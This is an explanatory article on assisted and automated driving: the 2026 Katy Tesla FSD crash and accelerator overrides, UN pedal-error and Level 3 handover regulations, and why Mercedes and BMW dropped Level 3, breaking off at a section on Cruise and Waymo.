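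In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed an extension to assisted driving rules that lets cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways but must hold it on all other roads, including city streets. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group, argues in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that the car does more of the driving while the person remains fully responsible, and that people are bad at supervising a capable machine for long periods and then intervening in a split second. The main safeguard checks that the driver is looking ahead, which does not show that the driver is thinking about the road.

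The regulation itself sets out the case for allowing more functions at Level 2. Assistance makes driving more comfortable and reduces the driver's workload, and manufacturers were developing functions that the older steering rules did not cover. Common requirements for monitoring, warnings and stopping are better than none. According to the regulation, systems may not always follow every country's traffic rules during manoeuvres, but the driver's continued involvement makes up for this.

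That last step is the weakest because it relies on supervision, which, according to the same introduction, is expected to decline as systems improve. Drivers in the Volvo experiments looked at an obstacle and still waited for the car to act, which supports ETSC's point about looking ahead. But ETSC's argument also applies to the Level 2 systems already on the road, and ETSC gives no crash figures for the new functions.

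Manoeuvres that the car starts also create a problem. A driver who must confirm an overtaking manoeuvre has a reason to check the mirror first. If the car overtakes unless she objects, a moment of inattention counts as consent, and she may have to judge a gap in the traffic after the car has begun to move into it.

ETSC also wants an EU road safety agency to investigate crashes independently, since Europe has no central body that collects crash reports as the American regulator does. UN Regulation 171 defines the crashes that matter for a manufacturer's monitoring as those that cause an injury needing medical attention or set off an airbag or similar device, with the system on, or at least on stand-by, at the moment of collision. A crash in which the driver switches the system off completely one second before impact would fall outside that definition. The American rule would still cover it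 if it was serious enough to report, because that rule includes any use of the system within 30 seconds of the crash.

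## Tesla in Katy, Texas, 2026: a driver who overrode the system

The Ford and Xiaomi drivers braked too late or not at all, whereas the driver in Katy, a suburb of Houston, pressed the accelerator before the crash. On the evening of 19 June 2026, his Tesla Model 3 continued straight past the end of a residential street and hit a house at more than 70 mph (113 km/h), killing Martha Avila, aged 76, who was inside.

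The car had Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, controls speed, stops at junctions and makes turns on both city streets and motorways. Despite the name, Tesla classifies it as a Level 2 system.

### Two accounts of the crash

The driver, a 44-year-old man delivering food for DoorDash, said the car had been driving itself. According to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026), he told police he was using FSD and told paramedics the car was on "Autopilot".

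Tesla disputed this within days. The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026) quotes Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, as saying the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent and was still pressing it after the crash. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, added that FSD drives slowly through residential streets.

Federal investigators at the NTSB published their first findings on 15 July in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The driver had engaged FSD, then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The two accounts are compatible because a driver can press the accelerator without switching FSD off. The speed limit was 30 mph, the road was dry and it was still daylight. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause or explained why the driver pressed the pedal.

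Covering Katy's *NTSB confirms Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving* calls the finding independent confirmation of Tesla's statement. "Independent" is slightly too strong, since the data came from a Tesla and the company is a party to the investigation. But the sheriff's investigators also downloaded data from the car's crash recorder and examined its videos, and security cameras filmed its path. There is little reason to doubt that the accelerator was fully pressed.

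### The last minute

The fullest account comes from the affidavit supporting the driver's arrest, reported in KPRC's *Driver charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Katy-area home* (2026). The affidavit presents the prosecution's case, and no court has tested it.

1. At about 8:02 p.m. the driver finished a delivery. On video he appeared alert and walked normally.
2. FSD slowed the car almost to a stop. He pressed the accelerator, and the car drove on through a stop sign.
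3. The car approached a left turn, and FSD switched on the indicator. He pressed the accelerator again, harder and harder, until it reached 100 per cent.
4. The car went straight on, reached 73 mph, hit a kerb, left the ground and crashed into the house at about 8:03. He had not touched the brake in the final minute.

The NTSB notes that traffic had to turn right at the end of the street, so the left turn may have been at an earlier junction.

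It is also unclear whether the driver or FSD was steering. According to court records cited in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), the steering wheel turned right when the car should have turned left. If the driver turned it hard enough, he switched FSD off. But speed alone could also have made the car miss the turn. At 20 mph, following a curve with a 10-metre radius requires a sideways acceleration of about 8 m/s², roughly the limit of the tyres' grip on a dry road.

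ABC7 Chicago reported that the final acceleration lasted six seconds. If the car sped up evenly from 15 to 73 mph in that time, it would have covered about 118 metres. After three seconds it would have been doing 44 mph with 78 metres still to go, and full braking would have stopped it in about 24 metres. The first mistake is easier to understand than the failure to correct it, as with the pilot who kept pulling back on the stick of Flight 447.

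### What the accelerator overrides

How much a driver takes over in an override depends on which control the driver uses. The table draws on three Tesla manuals: *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, *Collision Avoidance Assist* and an older *Model 3 Owner's Manual*. The first two are editions for markets outside the United States, so details may differ in the Katy car.

| Driver's action | Effect |
|---|---|
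| Presses the brake | FSD switches off |
| Presses the right scroll button on the wheel | FSD switches off |
| Turns the wheel with some force | FSD switches off |
| Presses the accelerator | The car speeds up, while FSD stays on and may not brake for obstacles |
| Accelerates hard during automatic emergency braking | Emergency braking stops |

In the fourth row, the driver controls the speed while FSD continues to steer, but the manual warns that the car may not hold its lane in curves and may ignore road signs. A driver who presses the accelerator to speed the car up also takes over the job of stopping for whatever is ahead, though he may think he is only making a small correction.

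According to the manual, the driver may "assist the system by lightly applying the accelerator" if FSD fails to move off properly at a stop sign or traffic light. Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* reports that many FSD users do this because they find the car's full stops slow. Someone who does it regularly has good reason to keep a foot near the accelerator while the car drives itself.

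Automatic emergency braking normally remains available. According to the older manual, it stops braking if the driver presses the accelerator from below 90 per cent to above it while the brakes are on, which lets the driver override a false alarm. It is less clear what happens if the pedal is already at 100 per cent before the system detects a hazard. The investigators have not yet reported whether emergency braking responded to the house.

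Evidence from *Benavides*, a Florida lawsuit over an earlier crash, supports the distinction between speed and steering. The Marquette Law School Faculty Blog's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (2026) reports that the driver had his foot on the accelerator with Autopilot on, which overrode the cruise control but left automatic steering, emergency braking and collision warnings on. The post is cautious about whether FSD works the same way, and the manuals add the exception for hard acceleration.

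Drivers learn some of this before they use FSD, since Tesla requires them to watch a video and pass a short quiz. The car's warning during an override seems less adequate. According to Tessie's *APP_w356_driverOverriding*, an entry in an independent list of Tesla alerts, the message "Cruise control will not brake" appears once the driver has pressed the accelerator for at least ten seconds. The entry concerns cruise control, but if FSD uses the same delay, a driver who crashed after pressing the accelerator for six seconds would not have seen the message. The cabin camera checks the driver's eyes and hands, so it can't detect which pedal the driver is pressing.

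### Why he might have pressed it

Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, alleging that he had recklessly accelerated and failed to brake. Weeks before the crash, he had searched online for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid". The searches make it plausible that he deliberately hurried the car through the stop sign, but they are much weaker evidence that he meant to drive at 73 mph towards a house, since an impatient driver would gain nothing by doing so.

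The driver said he had changed the music, looked at the navigation screen and "passed out". Hospital tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and he had no alcohol or common street drugs in his system. Such tests cannot rule out a brief faint. But he also said the last thing he remembered was driving on Highway 6. If that was before his final delivery, his memory gap includes a time when video shows him awake and walking, so the gap cannot show when he lost consciousness, or whether he did.

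Electrek favours another explanation, that he panicked and pressed the wrong pedal. This is opinion, but it fits several facts. The driver had just used the accelerator, never touched the brake and, by Tesla's account, kept pressing after the impact. The steady increase in pressure could come from someone who believes he is braking and pushes harder because the car is not slowing, even if it seems unlike a panicked stab at the pedal.

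The psychologist Richard Schmidt described this mechanism in 1989. A driver can intend to brake but press the accelerator, because foot movements vary slightly each time, and a turned body or an unusual starting position shifts them further. The driver feels a pedal and assumes it is the brake. When the car surges, the natural response is to press harder, as if the brakes were weak, which makes the car accelerate more. Being startled makes it harder for the driver to consider that the foot is on the wrong pedal.

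Schmidt was writing after a long dispute over the Audi 5000, whose owners reported that it had shot forward while they were braking. NHTSA's inquiry, also published in 1989, concluded that most of the drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal. It did not entirely clear the car, because a faulty idle control could make some Audis surge briefly. The surge was too weak to explain the crashes, but it might have startled drivers into pressing the wrong pedal.

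The Toyota inquiries two decades later found more problems with the cars. Toyota recalled millions of vehicles because floor mats could trap the accelerator or the pedal could be slow to return. NHTSA also asked NASA engineers to examine the electronics. In 2011 they reported finding no electronic fault that could explain the dangerous accelerations, but cautioned that this did not prove such a fault impossible. Data recorders from most of the crashed Toyotas that NHTSA examined showed no braking, which suggested pedal errors. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury nevertheless held Toyota liable for one crash after hearing expert evidence about defects in the car's software.

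Investigators in Katy checked for the mechanical causes known from Toyota and found no stuck pedal, interfering floor mat or other malfunction. The Audi case also raises the question of whether something the automation did prompted the driver's mistake. For example, a car that starts to turn when its driver expects it to go straight could surprise him into reaching for the brake. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the pedal and steering data alone cannot be used to determine what he intended.

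UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for 'pedal error'* reports that older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely than others to press the wrong pedal. In British crash data, seven out of eight pedal errors involved cars with automatic transmission. A clutch may offer some protection, but the British figure also depends on how many automatics are on the road and who drives them. The Katy driver was not in the older group, but group rates are weak evidence about an individual.

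### Responsibility for an override

Avila's family sued the driver and Tesla, alleging that the driver was negligent and that Tesla's systems were defective. The driver's use of the accelerator, which Tesla has emphasized, does not necessarily free the company from liability. The driver in *Benavides* had also pressed the accelerator, and the jury assigned him 67 per cent of the blame and Tesla 33 per cent. Electrek puts the verdict at $243 million.

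Dividing responsibility between the driver and the manufacturer is more convincing than arguing over which of them caused the crash. A driver who floors the accelerator on a 30 mph street has done something dangerous, even if by accident, and the manufacturer decides whether the car will keep accelerating. How much blame the Katy driver deserves still depends heavily on whether he acted deliberately, pressed the wrong pedal or was unconscious.

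### Protection against the wrong pedal

Japan has done the most to turn research on pedal errors into equipment. Its transport ministry, MLIT, certifies devices that owners can add to older cars. Some detect a wall or other obstacle and reduce engine power if the driver presses the accelerator hard. Others respond to the pedal alone. One of these sounds a buzzer, cancels the acceleration and brakes gently. Another cuts engine power after a sudden press, but only at speeds up to 8 km/h when the car is speeding up or 16 km/h when it is slowing down.

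Japan also proposed what became UN Regulation 175, on "acceleration control for pedal error". It covers cars without a clutch pedal and took effect on 23 June 2025. The United Nations lists 59 parties to it. The Japanese summary of the current version, MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要*, describes the main test. A car stands 1 metre, and then 1.5 metres, from an obstacle, and the tester presses the accelerator all the way down. The car passes if it does not hit the obstacle, or hits it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30 per cent slower than it would have been going with nothing in the way.

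Suppose a car normally accelerates at 4 m/s². Its speed after a distance *d* is √(2 × 4 × *d*), which gives these limits:

| Distance to the obstacle | Speed without protection | 30 per cent slower | Highest speed that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 10.2 km/h | 7.1 km/h | 7.1 km/h |
| 1.5 m | 12.5 km/h | 8.7 km/h | 8 km/h |

The regulation reduces the harm from a pedal error but may not prevent it. A 30 per cent cut in speed roughly halves the energy of the impact, yet a car moving at 7 km/h can still injure someone pinned against a wall.

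The first version tested cars only from a standstill, with a vehicle or a wall as the obstacle. MLIT explained in January 2026 that the revision adds pedestrians, light trucks of up to 3.5 tonnes, and cars creeping forward with the driver's foot off the accelerator. A creeping car must avoid the obstacle or limit its acceleration by the time of impact. The car must also give a visual warning and show when the driver has switched the protection off.

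In Japan, the stricter rules apply to new models from September 2030 and to existing models from September 2032. The Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Pedal Misoperation Prevention Devices for New Cars Starting in 2029* reports that Japan's original requirement starts in September 2028, or a year later for imported cars, and that South Korea has proposed its own requirement for passenger cars from January 2029. Work on a separate global technical regulation was under way in May 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *GTR on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error*, 2026).

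It is unclear whether any of this equipment would have helped in Katy. The tests cover a car that is stationary or creeping within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, but the Tesla had an open street ahead when its driver began to accelerate. Tesla's similar function, Obstacle-Aware Acceleration, works only below 16 km/h and when an object is directly in the car's path.

### When a car should refuse a command

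A car that always follows the accelerator will carry out its driver's mistakes, but letting it sometimes ignore the pedal may block the one action that could save someone. Whether the car should ignore the driver depends on what it can detect and how much harm a wrong decision would cause.

When a driver fully presses the accelerator 1 metre from a wall, it is better for the car not to accelerate. The driver almost certainly pressed the pedal by mistake, and the sensors need only detect the wall. If they detect a wall that isn't there, the driver loses a few seconds.

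Suppose she has stopped across a junction and a lorry is approaching from the side at 50 km/h. She has to move 10 metres to get out of its way. This takes 2.2 seconds at 4 m/s², but 3.2 seconds if the car halves its acceleration, and the lorry travels about 13 metres further in the extra time. A device that reacts only to a sudden press cannot distinguish her press from a pedal error. One that also requires an obstacle ahead would let her escape, which is a strong argument for obstacle detection.

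Even that condition can fail. If a driver is trapped on a railway crossing with a train coming, she should drive through the lowered barrier, but a sensor may treat it as an obstacle. She could still push through slowly if the system limited the car to a few kilometres an hour, but not if it stopped the car completely. UN Regulation 175 permits either design.

In Katy, the car had information besides the pedal input. It was on a 30 mph street, and FSD had been preparing to turn. Tesla could let drivers accelerate while FSD is on, but only to, say, 10 mph above the limit. At 40 mph the car would have had 30 per cent of the kinetic energy it had at 73. Such a cap would occasionally obstruct a driver who needs to accelerate out of danger, but few escapes on a residential street require more than 40 mph.

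A speed cap protects a driver who presses the accelerator believing it is the brake, without requiring him to notice his mistake. Switching FSD off completely after a hard press of the accelerator would be simpler and would remove any doubt about who is driving, but it could stop the steering in the middle of a turn and would leave the accelerator working.

Tesla has since announced a feature that does ignore the accelerator in some emergencies. Gear Live's *Tesla's FSD Can Now Take the Wheel While You're the One Driving* (2026) describes software that can switch FSD on by itself and steer around an obstacle when emergency braking may not be enough. During the manoeuvre, the accelerator has no effect, and pressing the brake slows the car more but does not cancel the steering. The driver can stop the manoeuvre only by turning the wheel forcefully. According to Gear Live, the feature works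 only on divided roads, which would exclude the street in Katy, and Tesla had not published how often it intervenes by mistake. A mistaken intervention could steer a fast car into the next lane and cause a crash, whereas a false alarm that reduces acceleration in a car park delays the driver by a few seconds.

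## Level 3 cars from Mercedes and BMW: rules for handing over and for stopping

Every driver in the crashes described so far was supposed to be watching the road. The driver of a Level 3 car doesn't have to while the system is driving, so the system must detect when it is reaching its limits, alert the driver in time to take over, and deal with the situation if the driver doesn't respond. Mercedes and BMW both sold Level 3 cars in Germany but dropped the feature from new models in 2026.

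Mercedes and BMW followed the international rules in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. When the regulation came into force in January 2021, it limited these systems to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation, but drivers can use the systems only where national traffic law also permits it. According to S&P Global (2026), only a few countries had changed their laws, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic.

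### When the car must ask for help

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". When the car must issue one depends on what has gone wrong.

| Situation | Examples | When the car must ask |
|---|---|---|
| Planned event | Motorway exit | Early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds |
| Unplanned event | Roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching ambulance | As soon as it detects the event |
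| Fault in the system | Failure of one sensor | As soon as it detects the fault |
| Severe fault | Loss of power supply, brake failure, sudden loss of tyre pressure | As soon as it detects the fault, and it may start to stop at once |

The car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blockage in its lane without relying on the driver, at any speed at which the system operates. The regulation therefore limits the top speed according to how far ahead the sensors can reliably detect things. They need a range of at least 46 metres for a top speed of 60 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h.

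At 130 km/h, a car covers 150 metres in about four seconds, which is too little time for a driver who is reading to respond. The car can stop itself within that distance. Braking at 5 m/s², the rate on which the regulation bases these ranges, it needs 130 metres, and the remaining 20 metres give the system about half a second to react.

Under UN Regulation 157, a sensor range of 60 metres allows a top speed of 80 km/h. That limit would have required a car like the Xiaomi SU7 to travel much more slowly, because its type of sensors became much less reliable beyond 60 metres. The SU7 could travel at 116 km/h because the driver of a Level 2 car is expected to see further than its sensors do.

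The regulation requires the system to recognise every situation in which it has to hand over, but it cannot rule out silent failures.

### Checking that somebody can take over

The car has to monitor the driver even though the driver may look away. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt, the car must issue a takeover request.

The car must also check that the driver is awake and able to respond. The regulation's examples of suitable signs are blinking, open eyes, deliberate head or body movements, and use of the car's controls. If the car has not detected at least two different signs within the last 30 seconds, it gives a distinct warning. If the driver does not react within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request.

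These checks are much less strict than Level 2 monitoring. They are meant to detect a driver who has fallen asleep or fainted, and by design, a driver absorbed in a film passes them easily.

### From an unanswered request to standstill

The table shows what happens when the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. It assumes that the car escalates the warning at the latest time the regulation allows and starts braking at the earliest. It also assumes that the car holds its speed until then and brakes at a constant 4 m/s².

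| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance covered from 60 km/h | Distance covered from 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and stops films and e-mail on its own screens | 0 m | 0 m |
| 4 s | Strengthens the warning and adds one that the driver can feel | 67 m | 144 m |
| 10 s | Begins the minimal risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights | 167 m | 361 m |
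| 14.2 s (from 60 km/h) or 19 s (from 130 km/h) | Comes to a standstill | 201 m | 524 m |

A car approaching its exit at 130 km/h must therefore issue its takeover request at least half a kilometre beforehand. It may slow down while it waits for the driver, but normally it may not stop until the manoeuvre begins. It must also keep responding to traffic, with full emergency braking if necessary.

During the minimal risk manoeuvre, the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², about half of full braking on a dry road. It may exceed this briefly to jolt the driver into responding, or when it has a severe fault. The limit protects the traffic behind. Suppose the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the Level 3 car brakes at 4 m/s², the gap shrinks by 9 metres. If it braked at 8 m/s² from 130 km/h, the gap would shrink by 54 metres.

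Once the car has stopped, the system switches off and the hazard lights stay on. The car must not drive off by itself, and the driver must restart the engine before using the system again.

The car takes longer to detect a sleeping driver. At 130 km/h, it could spend 30 seconds before it judges the driver unavailable, 15 seconds on the first warning, 10 on the takeover request and 9 on braking. It would travel about 2.1 kilometres over a total of 64 seconds. That is far longer than the 23 seconds in China's draft for Level 2, but a Level 3 car is designed to drive safely without supervision during that time.

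### What counts as taking over

The driver can switch the system off by steering firmly with their hands on the wheel, or by pressing the brake or accelerator firmly while holding the wheel. Pressing a pedal firmly without holding the wheel only makes the car issue a takeover request. After a request, holding the wheel is enough to switch the system off, provided the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking mainly at the road ahead.

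Two other rules address problems from earlier cases. The car is allowed to weaken or ignore a driver's input that is about to cause a collision. Tesla's system did neither when the driver in Katy floored the accelerator. When a Level 3 system switches off, the car must not drop into a Level 2 mode that keeps steering. It may only fade out its steering support while the driver gets used to the wheel, so the driver has less reason to assume that the car is still doing part of the driving.

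The procedure protects a driver who never responds better than one who responds too quickly. The driver has ten seconds to respond, but the car does not check whether she has understood the traffic in that time. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds and looks ahead can end the automation at once, although drivers in the Gothenburg experiment took about 15 seconds to return to their normal attention to the road. The regulation requires a check of where the driver is looking, but a camera cannot detect whether she has noticed a motorcycle beside her.

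The car also has no control over a phone or a book. It can stop a film on its own screen, but handheld devices delayed drivers most in the takeover experiments.

### Drive Pilot and Personal Pilot

Mercedes introduced Drive Pilot in 2022, and BMW followed with Personal Pilot L3 in March 2024. The table combines details from Mercedes-Benz's *Support speed of up to 95 km/h on German motorways* (2024), TÜV Rheinland's *Mercedes-Benz receives approval for highly automated driving up to 95 km/h* (2024) and BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*.

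| | Mercedes Drive Pilot | BMW Personal Pilot L3 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | S-Class and EQS | 7 Series |
| Top speed | 60 km/h at first, 95 km/h from early 2025 | 60 km/h |
| Roads in Germany | Motorways | Motorways with separate carriageways |
| Some of the conditions | For 95 km/h: right-hand lane, a vehicle ahead, more than 4 °C | Could be used in the dark |
| Price | From €5,950 | €6,000 |

Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023), a safety report whose text dates from 2019, before the launch, rules out using Drive Pilot in tunnels, at toll booths, in roadworks, or in heavy rain, snow or thick fog. The car used microphones to listen for sirens and asked the driver to take over when an emergency vehicle approached. In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph, in daylight and good weather, according to Dnistran's *The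 Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*.

Each of these limits is also a reason for a handover. The driver has to take over when entering a tunnel, when running into heavy rain, or to overtake at 90 km/h. Narrow limits make it easier to show that a system is safe while it is on, but they also interrupt whatever the driver is doing.

A Level 3 car needs backup components that a Level 2 car does not, so that it can keep driving after a technical fault. Mercedes-Benz's *Redundancy for safe conditionally automated driving* (2022) describes duplicated brakes, steering and power supply, including a second battery and steering motor. If one steering motor fails, the other can steer while the car waits for the driver to take over. Radar, cameras and lidar measure the surroundings in different ways, so that one can compensate for another, and a sensor in the wheel well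 detects a wet road.

According to Self Drive News' *A system for conditionally automated driving can be ordered for S-Class*, Mercedes's Drive Pilot gave the driver at most ten seconds to take over, the shortest wait the regulation allows. If the driver did not, it stopped the car. If the driver still did not respond, it called for help and unlocked the doors. BMW's system also brought the car to a controlled stop.

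Daniel Sperling, a transport researcher at the University of California, Davis, objected to this arrangement, telling Good Morning America that "a lot can happen in 10 seconds." Mercedes designed Drive Pilot to deal with urgent hazards itself throughout those ten seconds, so the objection is weaker than it would be if the car stopped driving when it issued the request. It applies better to the moments just after an early takeover.

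Legal responsibility is less clear. S&P Global states that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3. When Electrek journalists tried the car and asked about liability, Mercedes avoided saying so explicitly and repeated, "we stand behind our product." Neither statement settles how a court would divide the damages, especially if the driver had taken over a second before the crash.

The regulation requires a record of whether the person or the system was driving. The car must store each takeover request and its reason, each time the system is switched on or off, and each minimal risk manoeuvre. However, the times are in whole seconds and may be off by one second, so in a fast crash the record alone could leave tens of metres of the car's travel unaccounted for. The record must still show the order of events that share the same second, which makes it better than the log Xiaomi published.

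### Why both companies dropped Level 3

In January 2026 Mercedes announced that the revised S-Class would not have Drive Pilot. BMW then removed Personal Pilot L3 from the revised 7 Series, which was due that April. Both companies gave commercial reasons.

Mercedes spokesman Tobias Mueller said the company did not want to offer a system without much benefit to customers and expected a more useful one within two or three years, Dnistran reports. The Verge, quoted by Slashdot, reported that Mercedes also cited middling demand and high production costs. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it had reassessed American regulations, which differ from state to state. BMW cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. In March 2026, BMW's head of research and development, Joachim Post, said demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable.

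The explanation that drivers had trouble taking over comes from commentators, not from either company. *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), asserts that frequent takeover requests and the difficulty of keeping drivers suitably engaged contributed to the withdrawals, but it gives no evidence from the companies or their customers. The sources it cites for the withdrawals attribute them to demand, cost and narrow operating limits, as the companies do.

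The two explanations overlap, because a system that keeps handing back control is less useful. S&P Global says regular deactivation was one of the things that disappointed customers. That complaint is about convenience, and neither it nor the withdrawal shows whether handovers were safe. S&P Global describes these systems as low-volume demonstrators, so there is little experience on the road to judge from.

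Both companies now offer advanced Level 2 systems instead, which saves BMW money on lidar and Mercedes money on backup hardware. BMW's replacement allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h and costs €1,450 in the iX3, with a similar price expected for the 7 Series, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*. It costs about a quarter as much as BMW's Level 3 system and works at more than twice the speed. But the driver has to watch the road again and take over if the system fails, and people watched the road badly in the Volvo experiments and the Ford crashes.

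Mercedes is still pursuing Level 3 and told WardsAuto that it was developing a version for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). The sensors and computer of its new Level 2 system could largely support that version, but the car would also need duplicated steering, brakes and power supply.

### Driving assessors who kept watching

Level 3 allows drivers to stop watching the road, but some may not want to. To find out what a learner should be able to do before using a Level 3 car, Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied eight professional assessors from the Dutch driving licence authority, who train future driving examiners.

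The assessors rode in a Wizard-of-Oz car in real traffic jams in November 2024. Like the car in the Eindhoven study of automation surprise, it was a converted Renault Espace with a dummy steering wheel in the back. When the car slowed to 60 km/h in a jam, an experimenter offered the simulated Level 3 mode. The assessors knew they could then take their eyes off the road. They took over by pressing two buttons on the wheel. They also said aloud what they were thinking.

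In sessions that averaged 73 minutes, the eight assessors received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests to take over. They also took control 43 times without a request, often because the car left a large gap or held up other traffic. They kept checking the mirrors and looking for hazards while the system was on. One said, "Hands-off, brain-off; for me that doesn't work." When a request came without a visible reason, they looked for the cause, and some wondered what they had missed.

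This suggests that a takeover request should include the reason for it. If the screen shows that a tunnel is coming, the driver does not have to search for a hazard. Mercedes-Benz planned to show or speak the reason for each request, which would have met this need.

The assessors' vigilance is weak evidence that ordinary drivers would stay alert. Assessors watch traffic for a living, and one of them attributed his alertness to his job. Another said that most drivers would probably check their mirrors less. Having to talk about the drive also gave the assessors a reason to pay attention. In the Gothenburg experiment, participants were free to read or use their phones, and they spent more than half of the automated driving looking away from the road.

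The assessors also received handover requests unusually often, about every seven minutes on average if a request that became urgent is counted once. The experimenters issued some requests at random and did not all apply the same criteria. Some of the driving took place on roads with traffic lights, where such a system would not normally work. Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest that, with so many interruptions, watching continuously may take less effort than repeatedly looking away and back. If so, the assessors' behaviour partly reflects how the experiment was run, and even they might have been tempted to stop watching if the system had driven for an hour without a request.

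A language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, sorted the transcripts into five themes. Three other models produced similar themes, so the five are less likely to be an artefact of one model. But all four models used transcripts from the same eight people, and no human researcher analysed the transcripts independently.

The researchers propose that learners should show that they can actively supervise a car before they are allowed to look away. They compare this with pilots, who must first learn to fly by hand. A driving test could check whether a learner looks in the mirrors and finds the reason for a takeover request. But the Dutch test lasts about half an hour, so it could not show what that learner would do after months of uneventful trips.

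### New rules from the United Nations and China

In June 2026 the United Nations agreed on rules for automated driving in general, not only for lane-keeping on motorways. The rules distinguish features with a fallback user, a person who must be ready to take over, from features without one, which is roughly the difference between Level 3 and Level 4. If there is a fallback user, the car must check that this person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself into a "mitigated risk condition".

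The readiness check could reduce the problem of drivers taking over too early, depending on what counts as ready. A car can check that a driver's hands are on the wheel and her eyes are on the road, but it would need better evidence to determine whether she knows what is around her. The new term for the final state also describes a car stopped in a motorway lane more accurately than "minimal risk" does, because it means only that the car has reduced the danger.

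The rules exist in two legal forms, one of which is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. It does not by itself approve any car. Countries that voted for it must start the process of adopting it into their own law, but they may take time over this or decide against it.

The other is draft UN Regulation 185, which falls under the same 1958 agreement as UN Regulation 157. Countries that apply a regulation under this agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer does not need separate approval in each country. The draft has not yet been adopted. The United Nations notified the member states on 30 July 2026, and the regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The outcome will not be known until the end of January 2027.

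China's own standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars takes effect in July 2027, six months after its Level 2 standard. China has been stricter than Europe about hands-free driving. In April 2026 S&P Global reported that China did not allow it even at Level 3. A driver whose hands are already on the wheel can steer sooner but cannot easily type an e-mail, one of the uses BMW advertised.

### Whether stopping in the lane is safe

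Under all these rules the car eventually stops, and UN Regulation 157 requires it to stop in the place that reduces the risk most under the circumstances. That may be the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or, if nothing better is available, the lane the car is already in.

Stopping in the lane is reasonable in a traffic jam, because the vehicles behind are moving slowly and their drivers expect to stop. On an open motorway, a stopped car is the kind of obstacle that the two Fords hit. A driver approaching it at 130 km/h needs about 136 metres to stop if she reacts within 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². The Ford driver in San Antonio had almost three times that distance and did not brake.

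A Level 3 car that stopped out of sight ahead could be one of the stationary vehicles that Ford's cruise control was designed to ignore at high speed. The Ford could then hit it, even though the Level 3 car had followed its rules and the Ford had worked as designed. Hazard lights might alert the Ford's driver, but only if she was watching.

Two more fatal crashes in the United States, reported in September 2026, involved Teslas that had stopped in freeway lanes. The causes are redacted in the published reports, so it is unknown whether the driver, the assistance system or a fault stopped the cars. Privately owned Teslas are Level 2, so the crashes did not test the manoeuvre in UN Regulation 157. They are further evidence that a car stopped in a freeway lane can be deadly, whatever the reason for the stop.

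Because of this danger, the regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. Drive Pilot's restriction to the right-hand lane at 95 km/h would have helped, because in Germany the hard shoulder is usually next to that lane. But a car can change lanes only if there is a shoulder, a gap in the traffic and working sensors on that side.

Braking more gently than the maximum of 4 m/s² would give the car more chances to find such a place. A car slowing from 130 km/h at 2 m/s² travels 326 metres before it stops, twice as far as at 4 m/s². The regulation also normally requires the car to wait three seconds after the manoeuvre begins before starting a lane change. At 4 m/s², it would have slowed to 87 km/h by then, making it harder to merge with faster traffic.

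How far the car should drive before stopping depends on why it is stopping. If it is losing its brakes or power, stopping in the lane may be its best option. If the driver has fainted but the car is working normally, it could drive carefully for another kilometre to reach a shoulder or lay-by. The extra minute matters to someone who needs an ambulance, but so does being out of the way of lorries. The same choice arises with driverless taxis, which have nobody in the driver's seat to move the car afterwards.

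## Cruise and Waymo: failures in cars without a driver

In a driverless taxi, nobody on board has to look up from a phone and take the wheel within seconds. Google chose to build such cars largely for this reason. But people still have work to do when a driverless car fails, as two cases in San Francisco show. In October 2023, a taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured woman along the street while pulling over. In December 2025, a power cut left taxis run by Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, waiting at junctions for answers from overloaded staff.

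### Google's decision against handover

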